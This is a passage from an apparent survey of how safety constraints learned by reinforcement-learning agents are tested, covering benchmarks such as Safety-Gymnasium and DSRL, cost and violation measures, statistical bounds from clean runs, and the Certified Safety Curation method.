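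The tester also has to fix the budget and any other settings before looking at true violations on the new task. Otherwise, the tester uses the true cost both to choose the constraint and to test it.

### The usual test beds

Most studies use simulators that record the true cost. OpenAI released one of the best known, Safety Gym, in 2019, with three robots and three tasks. It depends on mujoco-py, a software package that lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it on a supported simulator and added more robots and tasks. Researchers have largely moved to the new version. A robot incurs a cost for entering a hazard zone, touching a pillar, touching or moving a fragile vase, or crossing a boundary. Other tasks limit the robot's speed.

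Safety-Gymnasium is still in use. *SGPC* (2026) tests agents on eight of its tasks with budgets of 25, 15 and 5. A newer benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), has similar costs for hazards, speed and boundaries, and adds limits on a robot's height and on which limbs may touch the ground.

DSRL, from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), is the usual choice for learning from fixed recordings. It contains more than 75,000 runs of 38 tasks, with a reward and a cost for every step. Of these tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from the similar Bullet-Safety-Gym, and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive, where the car must avoid collisions and stay on the road. A run is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the chosen budget. Agents trained with different cost limits produced all the runs, so the unsafe ones probably show skilful agents taking risks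 more often than they show beginners making mistakes.

DSRL is also still in use. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses it for all its experiments, and *DexDICE* uses all 38 tasks. The benchmark includes filters that make the data harder to learn from, such as one that relabels some high-cost runs as low-cost. Liu and colleagues list generalisation among the qualities to evaluate, but they mean coping with poor data and unfamiliar conditions, not new tasks. Testing transfer requires pairing up the tasks, as Baert and colleagues did when they learned rules from reaching a goal and applied them to pushing a box.

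*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for inferring constraints from safe runs. Five simulated robots each have a boundary on one coordinate, such as −3 for HalfCheetah. Two driving tasks, built from recordings of real motorway traffic, limit the car's speed to 40 metres per second or require a gap of at least 20 metres to other vehicles. A run is unsafe if it breaks the constraint at any step. The researchers trained an expert under each constraint, kept only its safe runs as demonstrations, and confirmed that agents without the constraint break it to earn more reward.

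The benchmark compared four methods over 100 test runs per task, and none did best throughout. All four became less safe when many of the expert's runs contained violations. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still used the HalfCheetah task, but only in a side comparison testing one part of their method.

### Measures with similar names

The crash rate is the share of runs that end in a crash. Correia and Alexandre counted crashes during training to evaluate DEFENDER, while most other studies test the finished agent. A violation rate can be the share of runs that contain a violation, as in the constraint-inference benchmark, or the share of time steps, as in the real-robot test of *DexDICE*. If every run has 1,000 steps, and one run in ten contains 10 unsafe steps while the rest contain none, the violation rate is 10 per cent by run and 0.1 per cent by time step.

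DSRL puts returns and costs on scales that allow comparisons between tasks. A policy with average return $R$ and average cost $C$, under a budget $\kappa$, has

$$R_{\text{norm}}=100\times\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C}{\kappa}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns observed for the task. A normalised cost of at most 1 is within budget. When the budget is zero, DSRL adds a small constant to the numerator and denominator of the normalised cost.

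Burnwal and colleagues also report a normalised cost when they evaluate OSIL, but on a different scale from DSRL's. They set 0 at the cost of a reference agent trained with the true costs, and 1 at the maximum cost. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 20, the budget is 25, the reference agent's cost is 15 and the maximum is 115. The policy's normalised cost is 20/25 = 0.8 on the DSRL scale and (20 − 15)/(115 − 15) = 0.05 on the OSIL scale, so figures from the two scales can't be compared directly.

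An agent with a low average cost can still do very badly in a few runs. Suppose one agent has a cost of 20 in every run, and another has a cost of 0 in 40 runs and 100 in the other 10. Both average 20 and meet a budget of 25. The mean cost of the worst 20 per cent of runs, called the conditional value at risk, is 20 for the first agent and 100 for the second. Burnwal and colleagues report this measure alongside the average.

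Tests of safety should also measure performance, because an agent that does nothing rarely breaks a rule. The constraint-inference benchmark counts the reward an agent collects before its first violation. On the motorway with the speed limit, a method that adds a learned penalty to the reward had the lowest violation rate, 14 per cent, but scored −19.3 on this measure. VICRL broke the limit in 24 per cent of runs and scored −0.9. Neither result is good enough for a real car, but the first method would look clearly better if only violation rates were reported.

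### False alarms and missed dangers

A filter's false-alarm rate and miss rate are meaningful only together, because a filter that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and one that always does misses no danger. Combining them into a single accuracy figure can mislead when unsafe runs are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, a filter that does nothing is 99 per cent accurate. A filter that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the safe runs is only about 95 per cent accurate, although it prevents most of the harm. The accuracy figure also doesn't show that about 50 of this filter's 59 alarms are false.

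Error rates per step can make a filter look much better than it is. Suppose a filter wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1 per cent of safe steps and ends the run each time. If the errors are independent, the share of safe 1,000-step runs that it stops is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63 .$$

To stop no more than 5 per cent of these runs, the filter can be wrong on only about one safe step in 20,000. False alarms often cluster, so the same number of them stops fewer runs. If false alarms on 0.1 per cent of steps came in bursts of 10, the filter would stop roughly 10 per cent of safe runs instead of 63. A study should therefore count the stopped runs directly instead of estimating them from the rate per step.

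The importance of a false alarm also depends on how the constraint is used. *DexDICE* learns which behaviour is safe from cautious demonstrations and sets its threshold to reject about 1 per cent of safe state-action pairs. A filter with that error rate would stop almost every safe run of 1,000 steps if it ended the run at the first rejection. DexDICE instead uses the threshold to decide how strongly a policy should copy each recorded step, so losing 1 per cent of the safe steps probably does little harm.

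### How much a clean record proves

An agent that breaks the constraint in a fraction $p$ of its runs has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ independent runs without a violation. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a violation | Violation rate still possible |
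|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a test consists of 50 runs, a common number, and all are clean, the true violation rate could therefore still be nearly 6 per cent. Lowering that upper limit below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, while a single violation in 50 runs raises it to 9.1 per cent.

Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. For the *DexDICE* test, one person recorded the demonstrations by driving a mobile robot around two obstacles. The trained robot then reached its goal in all 10 trials and never came too close to an obstacle, but the true violation rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The nearest competitor reached the goal in 8 of 10 trials. If the two methods were equally good, there would still be a 24 per cent chance that both failures would be the competitor's. The evidence on distance is somewhat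 stronger, because the competitor was too close to an obstacle 0.7 per cent of the time.

Runs of the same trained agent are also not independent evidence about the method. Burnwal and colleagues evaluated each policy on 50 runs and repeated the training five times. Even if all 250 runs had been clean, they would have come from only five agents. By the formula with $n=5$, up to 45 per cent of training attempts could still produce an unsafe agent. Likewise, a constraint that works perfectly on five randomly chosen tasks could fail on up to 45 per cent of the others, however many runs the tester makes on each.

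### Certified Safety Curation

Labels can also provide a guarantee about the training data. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) selects runs from a large collection, uses 200 yes-or-no labels to certify that most of them are safe, and trains a policy to copy them.

A neural network first learns to score states, using pairs of short clips labelled only with which clip is safer. A run's score is the average over its states. The method then draws 200 runs at random from the whole collection, and a labeller marks whether each one exceeded its cost budget. The method uses these labels to set the minimum score a run needs to be selected.

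The method starts with the top 15 per cent of runs and counts the unsafe ones among those that are labelled. It then calculates the probability of finding so few if slightly more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the selection were unsafe. If that probability is at most $\delta$, the selection passes and the method tries a larger one, up to the top 70 per cent. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed. If even the top 15 per cent fails, the method uses a cautious selection without a certificate.

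The main experiments used $\alpha=0.25$ and $\delta=0.1$. On average, 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall in the top 15 per cent. If a quarter of a large selection were unsafe, the probability of finding at most 4 unsafe runs among 30 would be 0.098, and at most 5 would be 0.20. The selection therefore passes with 4 unsafe runs, or about 13 per cent, and fails with 5. This maximum is about half the 25 per cent that the guarantee allows.

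Haroon and Fleming prove that the probability of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe is at most 10 per cent. This holds even if the scores are bad, because bad scores lead to refusals. When they repeated the random draw 2,000 times for each setting, at most 7.8 per cent of the draws in any setting produced a false certificate. However, the guarantee doesn't limit the probability that an issued certificate is wrong. On the Ant task, the method issued a certificate in less than 1 per cent of draws, and all of those certificates were false.

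The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks. Policies that copied all the runs did so on 2. Policies that copied only the runs known to be within budget also did so on 12, but that method needs a label for every run. Training a classifier directly on the 200 labels gave policies that stayed within budget on 11 tasks, so learning from clips added little safety. The main advantage of learning from clips was that it left the 200 labels available for the check.

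The method certified its selections on only 4 of the 15 tasks, so most of the successes came from uncertified selections. Certified data helped another learner, the Constrained Decision Transformer, which normally uses the cost of every step. It exceeded the budget by nearly 50 per cent on the two certified navigation tasks when trained on all the data, but stayed within budget in all 36 training runs when trained on certified selections from the four tasks.

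The certificate doesn't cover the policy's behaviour. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected runs were unsafe, below the 25 per cent limit, but the policy that copied them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore tested the policies separately. Their bound on the share of runs over budget, pooled over the 15 tasks, fell from 62.7 per cent for copying everything to 22.4 per cent, which still allows more than one run in five to exceed the budget.

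The guarantee also depends on the 200 labels being correct. If a labeller overlooked half of the unsafe runs, a selection certified as at most 25 per cent unsafe could be 50 per cent unsafe. The guarantee applies only to the collection from which the 200 runs came, so it does not show that the learned scores would detect unsafe runs on a new task. A tester could draw and label a fresh sample from that task and repeat the check.

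### Where the labels and the runs came from

The table compares the main studies by these points and by whether they tested new tasks.

| Method | Source of the labels | Source of the runs | New tasks tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFENDER | simulator, from crashes | trained agent | no |
| RLSF | simulator's true cost | agent during training | no, but a new robot |
| SafeMIL and OSIL | simulator's true cost | trained agents | no |
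| DexDICE, simulated tasks | simulator's true cost and reward | trained agents | no |
| DexDICE, real robot | driver's intention to be cautious or fast | one person | no |
| SafeQIL | none needed, all runs safe | one person | no |
| SECURE, coffee study | participants' own judgement | twelve people | no |
| SQRL | simulator, from failures | agent during training | yes, closely related ones |
| SAFER | simulator, from contacts | scripted controller | unclear, same goal with different objects |
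| Multi-task inverse constraint learning | none needed, all runs safe | planner and controller | only for the single-task version |
| CoCoRL | none needed, all runs safe | simulated drivers | yes |
| One-class decision trees | none needed, all runs safe | trained agents | yes |
| Certified Safety Curation | simulator's true cost | trained agents | no |

No study in the table both uses labels from people and tests on a new task. Even demonstrations from people are scarce. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded their own because they knew of no public set for Safety-Gymnasium.

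Labels based on a simulator's true cost are more accurate than a person's would be, especially when the cost is close to the budget. In Certified Safety Curation, a run with a cost of 26 is unsafe when the budget is 25. The simulator's label is always correct, but a person watching 1,000 steps could hardly tell 26 unsafe steps from 25. Haroon and Fleming simulated labelling errors, which made the selection less precise but caused no false certificates. Real errors may be harder to handle, because people can all overlook the same kind of danger.

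Knowing the true cost also makes it easy to choose clear examples. Burnwal and colleagues drew the safe runs in the SafeMIL data from the lowest-cost quarter of the recordings and the unsafe runs from the highest-cost quarter. Across the six tasks, the safe runs had average costs between 10 and 16, and the unsafe runs between 88 and 325. A person could probably tell such runs apart, but would have to estimate the cost of every run to find the highest-cost quarter.

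Even a study with human demonstrations can depend on the simulator's cost signal. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned SafeQIL and its baselines to improve the balance between reward and true cost, which a user with only the 40 demonstrations can't do. Results from fixed settings better reflect what such a user could expect. *DexDICE*, for example, used the same threshold for all 38 simulated tasks.

These experiments are also circular, because an engineer who can calculate the labels already has a cost function. The results show that an algorithm can recover known rules, mostly short ones about speed, contact or position, from little information. They are weaker evidence that it can learn rules nobody has managed to write down.

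A simulator's true cost is better suited to measuring the result. People could label a few dozen recordings without seeing the costs, and the simulator could then count the true violations of agents trained on new tasks. At the 0.8 seconds per frame that Saunders and colleagues measured, checking 300 runs of 1,000 steps by hand would take about 67 hours per task. The simulator records the cost while the agent runs.
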